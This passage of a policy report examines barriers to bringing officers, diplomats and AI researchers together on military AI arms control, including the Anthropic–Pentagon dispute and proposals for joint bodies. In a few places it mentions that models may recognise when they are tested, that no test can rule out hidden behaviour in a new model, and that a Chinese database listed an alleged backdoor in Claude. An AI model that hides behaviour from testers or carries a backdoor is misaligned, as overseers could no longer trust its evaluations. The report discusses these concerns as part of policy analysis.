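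The mix of participants is close to what Fujimoto and Benz want, but it also includes former officers. They have also done slow, careful work that official talks tend to skip, such as compiling their glossary. American and Chinese experts have since proposed nuclear-style safeguards for AI, which depend on knowledge of both command systems and software.

Like the scientists at Pugwash, these experts can try out ideas before officials can, but they cannot commit a navy or open a military laboratory. It is also hard to tell how much the talks influenced the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons or the official dialogue announced in September 2026, because both governments had other reasons to act.

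### Is expertise or willingness in shorter supply?

The talks on autonomous weapons are held back more by members' unwillingness to agree than by diplomats' lack of knowledge, the problem implied by Fujimoto and Benz's call for AI researchers to help lead arms control. After more than a decade of expert meetings, the members had agreed on a definition in September. Two months later, the talks stalled over the verb "negotiate", which the Russian delegation did not have permission to accept, and the ability to inspect all the code in every drone would not have changed that.

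The American votes in the General Assembly are further evidence of this. The American administration changed between 2024 and 2025, and the new one said it objected to global governance. No discovery about AI in that period made discussing its military risks less useful.

A lack of technical tools does not fully explain governments' unwillingness. It may be part of the American objection to a treaty, since a careful government has good reason to refuse a ban that nobody can verify, and better methods might change its mind. But it does not explain why the United States stayed away from informal exchanges that could not bind it, or why Russia objected to opening negotiations that would have covered verification.

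Some evidence also suggests that expertise is missing, or at least badly placed. The June agenda had to include the question of whether technical and policy people understood basic terms in the same way. At the US-China talks in Geneva in 2024, the American technical experts had no Chinese counterparts to discuss their evidence with. No forum appears to have defined "human control" in a way that an officer could measure during an exercise. States can leave such a phrase undefined in a declaration, but the experts drafting an instrument in 2027 will need to know what it requires.

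Whether the United States is willing to talk also depends on the forum. It skipped the UN exchanges in June but agreed three months later to an official AI dialogue with China. It seems to object less to discussing military AI than to doing so in a body where more than a hundred other states can set the agenda. China seems more comfortable at the UN, but it agreed to the bilateral dialogue too.

The Geneva talks include people who can explain how autonomous weapons fail, but Russia and the United States do not want a binding result. The United States and China have shown some interest in a practical arrangement with each other, but the published accounts of their September talks mention no officers or AI researchers. Adding experts would probably help most in the US-China talks, because the two governments have already agreed to talk and still have to decide what counts as an incident.

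## Which institutional barriers keep the groups apart?

If Washington and Beijing decided to send officers and AI researchers to their talks, those people would still need permission to say what they know, a common vocabulary, visas, and employers who could spare them.

UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, is the best source for views from outside the major powers. In 2025 it ran five regional consultations on military AI, in Seoul, Geneva, Islamabad, Nairobi and New York. Afina's *The Global Prism of Military AI Governance* summarises what participants said. It seldom names a country or reports how many participants agreed, so it is better evidence that an obstacle exists than of how common it is.

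### Secrecy

Governments normally let people see classified information only if they have a security clearance and need the information for their work. An officer who uses a targeting program meets both conditions but is not allowed to describe its failures to a foreign colleague. A university researcher who could explain those failures usually meets neither condition. Companies also keep things like model weights and training data secret, so even the army that buys a system may not know how it was made. Fujimoto and Benz note that current AI commitments rely on companies checking themselves.

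Unofficial talks have the same problem. Guest and Williams warn in *Topics for track IIs* that participants might unintentionally reveal how capable a country's or company's systems are. This gives the people who know the most about those systems the strongest reason to stay quiet.

At UNIDIR's consultations, many participants felt that earlier discussions had left out the defence sector. A few states thought some topics were too sensitive to discuss with anyone except defence officials. They saw value in talks between armed forces, which would include officers but exclude researchers.

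UNIDIR also asked officials, companies and academics to vote on ten assurances that a government might want when it buys AI. For decision-support systems, two of the ten received these shares of each region's votes:

| Region | Buyer sees all pre-deployment information | Independent third party reviews the system |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | 17.1% | 2.3% |
| Asia-Pacific | 14.7% | 1.1% |
| Europe and North America | 3.2% | 16.1% |
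| Latin America and the Caribbean | 14.8% | 11.1% |
| West Asia and the Middle East | 13.2% | 4.4% |

In Africa, Asia-Pacific and West Asia, participants wanted buyers to see the supplier's information but gave little priority to outside reviewers, the role researchers would have in a joint body. Some West Asian participants explained that government agencies do much of their region's research and that they feared foreign interference. The votes show priorities, so a low share (an even split would have given each assurance 10%) does not prove that anyone would refuse a review.

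The Pentagon has tried to reduce internal secrecy. A memorandum of May 2021 required the armed services to keep catalogues of their data. In January 2026 the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, repeated the instruction and gave them 30 days to hand over catalogues covering every level of classification. Hegseth complained that too much data was still "invisible to operators, engineers and industry", according to Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) explains that anyone who refuses to share data must now justify the refusal to a senior official within seven days.

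That deadline may work better than the 2021 memorandum did, but it helps only people who already work with the American armed forces. The neutron detector is still the best precedent for rivals, because it was used to check one fact and revealed little else.

### Language

Officers, diplomats and AI researchers use many of the same words in different senses. These are typical meanings:

| Word | In AI research | In the armed forces or diplomacy |
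|---|---|---|
| Safety | Keeping an AI system from doing harm that nobody intended | Preventing accidents that injure troops or damage equipment |
| Security | Protecting a model from theft and tampering | Protecting a state from attack |
| Risk | How likely a failure is and how much harm it would do | A danger to the mission or the troops, which a commander may accept |
| Autonomy | How much a system can do with little supervision | Whether a machine decides to attack |
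| Verification | Checking that a program meets its specification | Checking that another state keeps an agreement |

An engineer who reports that a system "passed verification" may mean only that it does what its designers specified, but a diplomat could take this as evidence that a state is keeping its promise. Translation adds to the confusion because Chinese ordinarily uses one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security.

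American and Chinese experts also differ over terms that a treaty would need. Under the American glossary from Brookings, meaningful human control requires operators to make informed, conscious choices, know enough to judge whether an attack is lawful, and have proper training and a tested weapon. Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024) calls the phrase a scholars' concept, not an official military term. The Chinese experts take it to mean that a person confirms critical steps, such as verifying the target and approving the strike. An officer who clicked "confirm" at every step while looking at a blurred image could meet the Chinese definition but not the American one.

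The two glossaries also define autonomous weapons differently. The American definition includes weapons that an operator can override. The Chinese glossary repeats the five traits of weapons that China calls unacceptable: they are lethal, involve no person at any point in the mission, cannot be stopped, kill regardless of the target or circumstances, and learn in ways that people cannot predict. A weapon with a working off switch could be autonomous by the American definition but lack the third Chinese trait, because it can be stopped.

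The word "catastrophic" is just as troublesome, because it is applied to harms of very different scale. The American glossary reserves "catastrophic risk" for events that would permanently harm at least 20% of a nation's people, or make half of its infrastructure or livable environment unusable. For the United States, 20% is about 68 million people, so the destruction of New York City would not qualify. Yet Xu and colleagues counted a single nuclear strike by an AI agent as catastrophic behaviour.

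States at UNIDIR's consultations disagreed even about the word "responsible". Some thought that making weapons more lethal could never be responsible, while others saw a responsibility to develop military AI, as long as it complied with international law.

At the Geneva exchanges in June 2026, delegates had one hour to discuss whether technical and policy communities understand basic concepts the same way. The UN Office for Disarmament Affairs put six other questions to them in the same session, including how AI safety differs from AI security.

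The American and Chinese experts who wrote the glossaries have had more time. According to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, they discussed their first six terms in Munich in February 2024. They compared their governments' definitions without trying to agree on common ones, so disagreements could not delay the list. The first American glossary appeared that August. According to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025), the two teams proposed 20 more terms in February 2025, all related to AI risks, and each side defined nine of them. The Americans added those nine to their glossary in March 2025 and one more in January 2026.

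The glossaries have usefully exposed disagreements, but they have grown slowly and have no official standing. They also compare countries, not professions. The American glossary takes many of its definitions from Pentagon documents, so it gives little idea of where an officer and an AI researcher from the same country would misunderstand each other. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations asked for glossaries that cover both languages and professions.

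### Pace

Arms control talks can last longer than several generations of AI models:

| Process | Start | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents at Sea Agreement | American proposal, March 1968 | Signature, May 1972 | About 4 years |
| Talks on autonomous weapons | First expert meeting, May 2014 | Deadline for an instrument, 2028 | About 14 years |
| A new generation of OpenAI's models | GPT-4, March 2023 | GPT-5, August 2025 | 2 years 5 months |
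| An update within a generation | GPT-5, August 2025 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | 4 months |
| Pentagon's target for adopting a new model | Public release | Ready for military use | 30 days |

If a company updated its model every four months, it would release six versions while the Geneva group worked on its instrument in 2027 and 2028. Test results presented at the first meeting might describe software that was no longer in use by the last meeting.

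The Pentagon's January 2026 strategy requires suppliers to be able to deploy their latest models within 30 days. Forecast International's *The U.S. DoD's AI Acceleration Strategy* (2026) quotes the instruction that this "shall be a primary procurement criterion". The target does not show how often units actually change their software, but a supplier that wanted another month for exercises with human operators could lose the contract to a faster competitor.

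Diplomacy is slow partly because governments need internal approvals. Participants told UNIDIR that endorsing even a non-binding text could require clearances from several offices. A few states first saw the final document of the 2024 summit on responsible military AI at the summit itself, which left no time to get these clearances.

Those summits were a way to move faster than treaty talks, and their three texts came only 19 and 17 months apart, but governments still needed time to decide whether to endorse them. The third text drew far fewer endorsements. American and Chinese reluctance was one reason, and Afina's account, written before that summit, suggests another. States without a national policy on military AI found it hard to endorse anything, although many of them kept attending the consultations.

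### Staffing

Small states often have nobody whose main job is military AI. Some told UNIDIR that no ministry was clearly responsible for it, and that separate invitations to two ministries had caused quarrels within the government. Others could not afford to attend every forum, so they gave priority to the UN. Participants from Latin America and the Caribbean said their region had no network of experts on the subject, and that some governments mainly consulted their defence colleges.

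Turnover causes trouble even in governments with enough staff. Participants said that the officials handling the subject change and that nobody preserves what their predecessors knew, which made some states reluctant to commit to anything. American military officers usually change posts every two or three years, so about five could hold the same post in turn between the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons and the 2028 deadline. The seismologists' group, by contrast, had two chairmen in 20 years.

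The United States had an independent Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1961 until 1999, when the State Department absorbed it. Governments have reorganised the arms control offices repeatedly since the late 1990s, according to *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices* (Kimball, 2025). In April 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced another reorganisation, which would cut the department's US-based staff by 15% and merge its arms control and nonproliferation bureaus. Current and former officials warned Kimball that senior officials would have less time for these subjects and that specialists might leave.

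Some specialists soon lost their jobs. In July 2025 the State Department cut more than 1,000 staff, according to Senator Jeanne Shaheen (*Ranking Member Shaheen Opening Remarks at Hearing on State Department Reforms*, Senate Foreign Relations Committee). Most of them probably did not work on arms control, but one adviser on chemical and biological weapons, who managed programmes worth over $50 million, described their own dismissal in The Foreign Service Journal (2025). The department also fired all five civil servants in its office for critical and emerging technology, Cybersecurity Dive reported. A former official told Nextgov that the cuts hampered plans for a larger science and technology bureau (*State Department cuts hit cyber diplomats doing international engagements*, 2025). Six months later, the Pentagon ordered its own departments to use special pay to hire AI specialists faster.

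DiNanno (2026), the official in charge of the merged bureau, presented the reorganisation as a remedy in *Arms Control and Transforming International Security Functions at the State Department*, telling senators that the two old bureaus had often been at odds and now worked together. A new Bureau of Emerging Threats would also deal with hostile uses of AI. DiNanno's list of early successes includes agreements on civil nuclear power but none on military AI. The job now also covers counterterrorism and drug trafficking, and DiNanno had to account for coca eradication in South America in the same testimony. This range of duties gives some support to the officials' warning about time.

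DiNanno also wants an AI system to verify compliance with the Biological Weapons Convention in the "very near term". That would require people who understand both AI and treaty verification, and critics feared the department would lose that expertise.

UNIDIR's consultations have been a partial remedy for smaller states. African participants said that many of their countries' AI strategies dated from 2024 and 2025, and credited the previous year's consultations with raising interest. UNIDIR was reporting on its own work, and governments might have written those strategies anyway. But states with a national position found it easier to endorse the summit texts, so helping other states draft one may be an inexpensive way to involve them. Participants worried that cuts to international aid would leave nobody to provide that help.

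### Rewards and access

AI researchers usually advance by publishing. Work on arms control can bring academic credit, as when Fujimoto and Benz presented their argument at a leading AI conference, but a researcher who spent months testing a classified system might have nothing to publish. Diplomats have a similar problem, because the State Department, the Carnegie Endowment found, has long favoured work on regions and countries over subjects such as nonproliferation. An ambitious diplomat may prefer the China desk to arms control, although Carnegie thought Rubio's reforms could help correct that imbalance.

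People who want to take part may be unable to travel. DiNanno testified that American visa denials meant to protect sensitive technology more than doubled in 2025 and mainly affected Chinese nationals. He gave no totals and did not say whether any of those denied visas were going to policy meetings, but a Chinese AI researcher would be likely to face such a check. Participants in UNIDIR's consultations had also faced visa problems for the summits on military AI and struggled with the reliance on English. In Asia-Pacific, institutions were short of money and depended partly on philanthropy, and the Pacific Islands were often missing from discussions.

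Export controls restrict what people from different countries may tell each other when they meet. Under American rules, giving a foreigner controlled technical data about a weapon counts as an export, even at a seminar in Washington. Published research is exempt, which pushes international discussions towards work that is already public. The United States has made defence transfers easier for Britain and Australia, but discussing controlled data with China would require an exception for a rival.

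Access to commercial models is shrinking too. Tsinghua CISS reports that American officials have considered extra security reviews of Chinese models. A Chinese government database listed what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and the Chinese company Alibaba then banned staff from using it. Tsinghua CISS fears that such measures could undermine the official dialogue. They could also disrupt one of the simplest joint projects, in which both countries test the same commercial model.

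The unofficial US-China dialogue got around some travel problems. Its members meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic, according to Brookings (2025), and the teams have stayed largely the same. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) records 14 rounds by June 2026. This has worked for a small group with institutional backing, but a researcher in a poorer country would still need someone to pay for the trip. UNIDIR let participants join some of its consultations online, which saves money but suits confidential discussion poorly.

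### Which barriers can procedure remove?

The barriers differ in how much organisers can do without a decision by political leaders. From easiest to hardest, they rank as follows:

1. **Language.** Experts can write parallel definitions without a minister's approval. The next glossary could have separate entries by an officer, a diplomat and an AI researcher.
2. **Rewards and access.** Organisers can pay fares, hire interpreters and choose a country that admits everyone. Universities can give credit for unpublished work. Only governments can relax visa rules and export controls.
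3. **Pace.** Diplomats can circulate drafts earlier and agree on tests that apply to each new model. But the Pentagon's leaders would have to decide that a failed or unfinished test outweighs the 30-day target.
4. **Staffing.** Ministries and armed forces can overlap postings, so that newcomers attend a meeting with the people they replace. Hiring specialists and keeping them depends on budgets and on what a government considers important.
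5. **Secrecy.** Organisers can narrow the questions, but only a government can allow its officers to discuss a classified system with a rival. It could begin with a system it no longer uses, whose failures would reveal less about its present forces.

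## Can AI researchers work with armed forces and stay independent?

An AI researcher with a clearance, a visa and enough time may still have reason to soften bad news. The people who know a military AI system best usually work for the company that sells it, the army that uses it or a government-funded laboratory.

Google's staff faced this conflict in 2018, when the company was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a protest letter, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but it dropped that pledge in February 2025. Other contractors continued the work, and Palantir now makes the Maven Smart System.

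A year later the Pentagon clashed with another AI company, Anthropic. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) compares this dispute to the tensions over Maven. But in 2018 employees opposed their own company and the Pentagon found other suppliers, whereas in 2026 the company itself objected and the government tried to punish it.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

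American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California recounts the history in the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic received a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it won an agreement worth up to $200 million. The agreement let the Pentagon use Claude for offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce these limits and could not see how the Pentagon used the model.

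In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". In January 2026 Hegseth ordered his department to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous warfare. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that the company's proposals came from "our understanding of how these particular models behave". Anthropic considered Claude too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare and argued that AI allows kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

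Governments need technical judgements from AI researchers, such as the argument about reliability. The argument about surveillance is mostly about what the law should allow, and a software company has no special authority on that.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February 2026. According to Anthropic's head of policy, whose account the government did not dispute, Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over his department. He gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would either declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Lin later pointed out that the first threat treated Anthropic as a danger to national security, while the second treated it as essential.

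Amodei refused on 26 February. He wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions, but that some uses were beyond what the technology could do safely and reliably. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also barred defence contractors from doing any business with it, even non-military business.

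Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, justified the designation in a memo. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and wrote that the company wanted a role in approving operations. He later said Anthropic had stated at a December meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time for an exception to one of its limits. A commander under attack would have good reason to reject that arrangement.

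Michael also complained that Anthropic's leaders had questioned a use of Claude during active operations. He was referring to a remark that an unnamed executive had made to another supplier. The court record doesn't show whether the executive doubted Claude's abilities, the legality of the operation or something else, and Amodei told the Pentagon that the company had no objection. The complaint matters to researchers who assess military systems because they have to be able to ask, without appearing disloyal, how an army uses them.

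Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which reached opposite results:

| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A defence procurement law, section 3252 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | For the Pentagon by 2 to 1, 25 September 2026 |
| Was there a risk? | No evidence that Anthropic would sabotage Claude | The Pentagon could reasonably fear tampering |
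| Was the action constitutional? | No, it was retaliation for public criticism | Yes |

Lin relied on facts that the government had not disputed, including that Anthropic cannot access, change or shut down a model once it is running on the Pentagon's systems. The government then argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future version. Lin also cited an email in which Michael told Amodei "I think we are very close here" the day after Hegseth formally signed the designation.

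In Washington, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" (Huamani, 2026, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). At the hearing in May, he had said that AI would be totally different in three months (Axios, 2026, *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments*). The worry about manipulation is harder to answer than the claim about wartime interference, because no test can yet rule out hidden behaviour in a new model. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, had said at the hearing that she saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

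The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision gave the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the court would probably agree. The court had apparently not decided by early December. In August, Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was likely to appeal against Lin's ruling.

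### What other companies accept

Other AI companies had already relaxed their rules. OpenAI dropped its general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors that November. Hours after the Pentagon broke with Anthropic, OpenAI announced its own agreement, saying it had accepted lawful uses in general but kept limits on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. In a leaked memo, Amodei dismissed the agreement's safeguards as "safety theater", though he was criticising a competitor that had just gained from Anthropic's loss. By June the Pentagon was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI as replacements for Claude, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026).

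Because Hegseth's instruction covers every AI contract, a supplier's published policy now matters less than the contracts it signs. A limit tied to existing law or Pentagon policy is weaker than it looks, because the government can change both, and the Pentagon is already revising its directive on autonomous weapons. By contrast, Anthropic's two limits would have applied even to lawful uses.

Usage terms also do little to restrain people who never signed a contract. Researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces built a military language model, ChatBIT, from a version of Meta's Llama that anyone could download, although Meta's rules prohibited military use. Scale AI's Defense Llama comes from the same family of models.

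### Refuse, take part or advise

Some researchers refuse all military work. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, left the United States for Canada in the 1980s partly because he did not want Pentagon funding. Refusal protects researchers from pressure from military customers, but it can leave decisions to less scrupulous contractors. Palantir's role in Maven supports this concern, as does how quickly the Pentagon found possible replacements for Claude. Refusal has more effect when many people with scarce skills refuse together. Google's staff won a pledge that lasted more than six years, although it bound only one company.

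Amodei chose to work with the Pentagon and set limits. This worked for about two years, during which Anthropic's restrictions stayed in force and the Pentagon did not call them a security risk. But Anthropic had to trust the Pentagon to observe the restrictions, and the company lost influence once other suppliers offered terms with fewer restrictions.

Researchers who work with armed forces can also make weapons seem more respectable. Anthropic is known for its work on AI safety, so a government could cite its cooperation as evidence that military AI is in responsible hands. The company's refusal in February weakens this criticism, because it expected the full sanctions to cost it billions of dollars in 2026 revenue. The government replied in court that Anthropic's valuation had risen since then, which Judge Lin attributed to her March order suspending the sanctions.

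The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* makes a different objection, that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public. A supplier that can withhold or restrict vital technology may create a danger even if it means no harm. This is a serious argument against letting a company decide what an army may do, but not against a supplier reporting its product's weaknesses and declining to sell it for a use the supplier considers unsafe, if the army can buy elsewhere. Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

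Other researchers advise on arms control but decline weapons work. Laura Nolan, an engineer who left Google over Project Maven, later campaigned for a treaty on autonomous weapons. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the American atomic bomb project during the Second World War and later helped found the Pugwash conferences. Such advisers avoid endorsing a weapon, and a treaty they helped write would also bind contractors. But until governments agree on such a treaty, contractors and their customers decide what to build. Advisers may also lack the knowledge or standing to persuade officials, as the Pugwash scientists found with their "black boxes".

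Hans Bethe's career shows that a scientist can work on weapons and stay independent. He had led the theoretical division at Los Alamos, but he later supported a nuclear test ban. He também presented the theory that countries could hide tests in underground caverns, even though it weakened the case for a ban. Governments need insiders like Bethe to test military AI, but they also need advisers like Nolan, who have no stake in its success.

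### Could military demand close AI research?

Military work may affect even researchers who avoid it. In a 2024 paper that Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Riley Simmons-Edler and colleagues warned that AI-powered weapons threaten the independence of research as well as international stability. They wanted universities to guard against harmful uses of AI while preserving scientific freedom.

Their 2025 follow-up, *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, explains how the damage could happen. Civilian and military AI are unusually close, so an army can quickly adapt a university's discovery. A government therefore has a reason to restrict publications and researchers' travel, and if it is unsure which discoveries matter, it may restrict more than it needs to. A university laboratory could come under classification rules, or a defence-funded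 laboratory could take over its projects. Staff might end up working for the armed forces without being clearly told or being able to opt out. The paper gives these as examples of a risk, without figures on how often they occur.

The evidence since then is mixed. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers to avoid visiting the United States. American visa checks have also tightened. In the Anthropic case, 38 employees of major AI companies told the California district court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the dangers of AI. Lin agreed that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking out.

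That pressure came from open retaliation, not secrecy, and Anthropic still criticised the government. Researchers also still publish studies of how commercial models behave in simulated wars. Companies had begun withholding details of their models for commercial reasons, so it is hard to tell how much of the secrecy comes from military demand.

### Researchers in China and in government laboratories

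Researchers in China have less freedom to oppose their government. A 2017 law requires citizens and organisations to support state intelligence work. The American government also threatened to compel Anthropic, but the company could publish its refusal and sue. There appears to be no public case of a Chinese AI company doing the same. A few have made narrower promises. In 2022, for example, the robot maker Unitree and five other robotics companies pledged not to weaponise their general-purpose robots.

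A Chinese researcher's silence at a joint meeting may therefore be weak evidence of what they think. This is another reason for both sides to test the same commercial model, since neither would then have to trust that the other's researchers are independent.

Government laboratories have a milder version of the problem. Fujimoto and Benz's laboratory belongs to the US Department of Energy, but they write in their own names and state that their views are not the department's official position. Paul Lushenko of the US Army War College makes a similar statement in the 2025 paper with Simmons-Edler. His participation shows that an army employee can publicly call for limits on the army's weapons. These statements keep readers from mistaking the papers for government policy, but readers cannot tell from them whether the writers left anything out.

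Staff at such laboratories can also have their work interrupted by a dispute that doesn't involve them. After Trump's order in February, the National Nuclear Security Administration, which oversees America's nuclear weapons laboratories, told its teams to pause work that used Claude.

### Which safeguards would help?

Disclosing interests is the easiest safeguard, and it can make a witness more persuasive. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that employees of OpenAI and Google filed, in their personal capacities, a brief supporting Anthropic. Because they named their employers, the judges could see that they were defending a competitor. But disclosure does not remove a conflict of interest, and researchers may be unable to disclose classified funding.

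Mixed funding would help a research group survive if one sponsor withdrew. If a defence ministry provides 80% of a group's budget and withdraws it over a critical report, the group could close, but it might survive losing 20%. Funders should also be independent of one another. Anthropic had many civilian customers, yet Hegseth tried to cut off some of its income from outside the Pentagon by forbidding defence contractors to deal with it, and more than 100 business customers contacted the company with concerns. A research group could reduce this risk by including funders that do not depend on Pentagon contracts, such as foundations or foreign governments.

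Published dissent would show diplomats where experts disagree and why. It would have been useful in 1959, when American and Soviet seismologists divided along national lines, because a scientist who broke with his own delegation would have been especially credible. Dissenters need protection from retaliation, but the two court rulings leave it unclear how much protection American law provides. If the evidence is secret, dissenters could write a classified version for officials and publish only their conclusion.

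The most useful safeguard is to separate those who assess a system from those who sell it, because disclosing a conflict of interest doesn't remove it. The Pentagon partly did this with Claude. Its own staff and outside cloud providers tested each new version before approving it, and Anthropic neither performed nor supervised the tests. But cloud providers can earn money from hosting a model, and the Pentagon wants to deploy new models within 30 days. An assessor should therefore be independent of both buyer and seller, with a fixed budget and a fee that does not depend on the result. It would still need the military's permission to examine a classified system, so the military should have to explain any refusal in writing.

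## How could a joint body be organised?

An independent assessor still needs someone to appoint them, let them onto a base and act on what they write. The same goes for a joint body, meaning any standing arrangement in which officers, diplomats and AI researchers work on the same task. Existing institutions and proposals offer five models:

| Model | Convener | Members | Access to secrets | Decision rule | Likely output |
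|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical group attached to negotiations | The negotiating states | Specialists whom governments send | Whatever each government brings | Usually consensus | A tested method |
| Standing advisory board | The head of a treaty organisation | Experts whom member states nominate | Some, under secrecy agreements | Consensus, with minority views recorded | Regular advice |
| Assessment panel | The UN or a group of governments | Scientists from many countries | None | Discussion until the authors agree | A public report every few years |
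| National commission | One country's president and legislature | Former leaders from business, politics, the armed forces and intelligence | Possibly high, but only to its own country's | Its own rules | Recommendations to one government |
| Unofficial dialogue | Research institutes | People who speak for themselves | None | No formal decisions | Shared terms and proposals |

A technical group has the best record of cooperation between rival states, because the seismologists who designed the monitoring network for the nuclear test ban worked in one. Such a group would need a parent body, and the autonomous weapons talks in Geneva could host it in 2027 and 2028 if no member state objected.

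A standing board needs an organisation to advise. At the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, the director-general appoints the Scientific Advisory Board and passes the board's advice to member states. Military AI has no treaty and therefore no director-general, but a new body could still adopt similar rules to the board's.

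Assessment panels suit subjects where the evidence is public and changes slowly. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) produced six full assessments in its first 37 years, or about one every six years, which is too slow for software that changes every few months.

A national commission could learn more secrets than the other bodies, but only from its own country. In *The Path to AI Arms Control*, Kissinger and Allison based their proposed commission on the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, whose 2021 recommendations guided American military and intelligence programmes. They wanted it to propose mandatory safeguards, such as stress tests before a company releases a model. These safeguards might make American systems safer, but China would not help write them and would have no particular reason to adopt them.

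Unofficial dialogue needs the fewest permissions, so it is the option two rivals could start soonest. Its main weakness is that governments can ignore it. Governments could partly fix this by promising in advance to respond to whatever the group produces.

### May the UN's scientific panel study military AI?

The United Nations already has an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, but it is not allowed to study military AI. The resolution that created it, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), restricts the panel's activities to "the non-military domain".

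Diplomats tightened this restriction during negotiations. In the second revision of the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), the phrase only described an earlier agreement on digital cooperation. In the third draft, the resolution itself "does not touch" the military use of AI. The fourth, from July 2025, extended the limit to the panel's own activities, and the Assembly adopted that wording in August.

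The exclusion of military AI appears in the preamble, not in the numbered paragraphs that set out the panel's duties, but the panel follows it. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) omits autonomous weapons and every other military use of AI, as well as the malicious use of chemistry and biology where it concerns the military domain.

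Officers and diplomats therefore cannot ask the panel to assess a targeting program. They can still use its findings on civilian AI, such as the lack of a measurable standard for human oversight and the ability of some models to recognise when they are being tested. The panel's first full report, which the United Nations (2026) says is due in 2027, may add more such evidence.

The General Assembly may reconsider the panel's terms at its 82nd session, which begins in September 2027. States could remove the restriction then, but that would be risky because governments that tolerate a civilian panel might oppose one that examined their weapons. The panel also seems to lack the right members. Minkara, of the UN's information centre in Washington, lists their backgrounds as academia, companies, civil society, governments and international organisations, but does not mention armed forces. A separate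 military body could cite the panel's work without putting the panel at risk.

### The proposal for one UN forum

In Just Security's *AI in the Military Domain*, Vestner and Cleobury (2026) propose bringing the scattered talks on military AI into one UN forum. Both work at the Geneva Centre for Security Policy. They favour an open-ended working group, which any UN member could join. It would focus on a few subjects, such as confidence-building measures or the design of responsible systems, and produce recommendations. Most states at the June 2026 exchanges in Geneva wanted a new process open to all UN members, and many preferred an open-ended working group.

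The forum's decision rule would be hard to choose. Under the General Assembly's voting rules, a majority could adopt recommendations over American and Russian objections, and those two governments would probably ignore them. A consensus rule might persuade both to take part, because either could then block a result it disliked. Russia said in Geneva that it could accept a dialogue that worked by consensus and included all the big powers, and suggested the UN Disarmament Commission as the host. But the Commission could meet only informally in 2026, because the United States had opposed putting emerging technologies on its agenda. China supported a new UN process.

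Vestner and Cleobury think the current American administration would almost certainly stay out of the forum. They argue that a forum is still universal if every state may join, even if some don't. That is a fair answer to a charge of exclusion, but it doesn't make the forum more useful for preventing a clash between American and Chinese drones.

They wrote in July, before the Review Conference extended the autonomous weapons talks to 2028. A new forum could now leave those weapons to the existing group and take up decision-support systems instead. The authors' worry about tired delegations is still valid, because states have recently had to staff UN working groups on biological weapons, cyber security and outer space, and Kenya will host another summit on responsible military AI in April 2027. The Just Security article reports that the United States has suspended work on its own Political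 Declaration, which removes one burden.

A forum with up to 193 delegations could not draft a technical form or run an experiment. It would have to give that work to a smaller group, where military leaders, diplomats and AI researchers would do most of their joint work.

### Could an AI conference supply the science?

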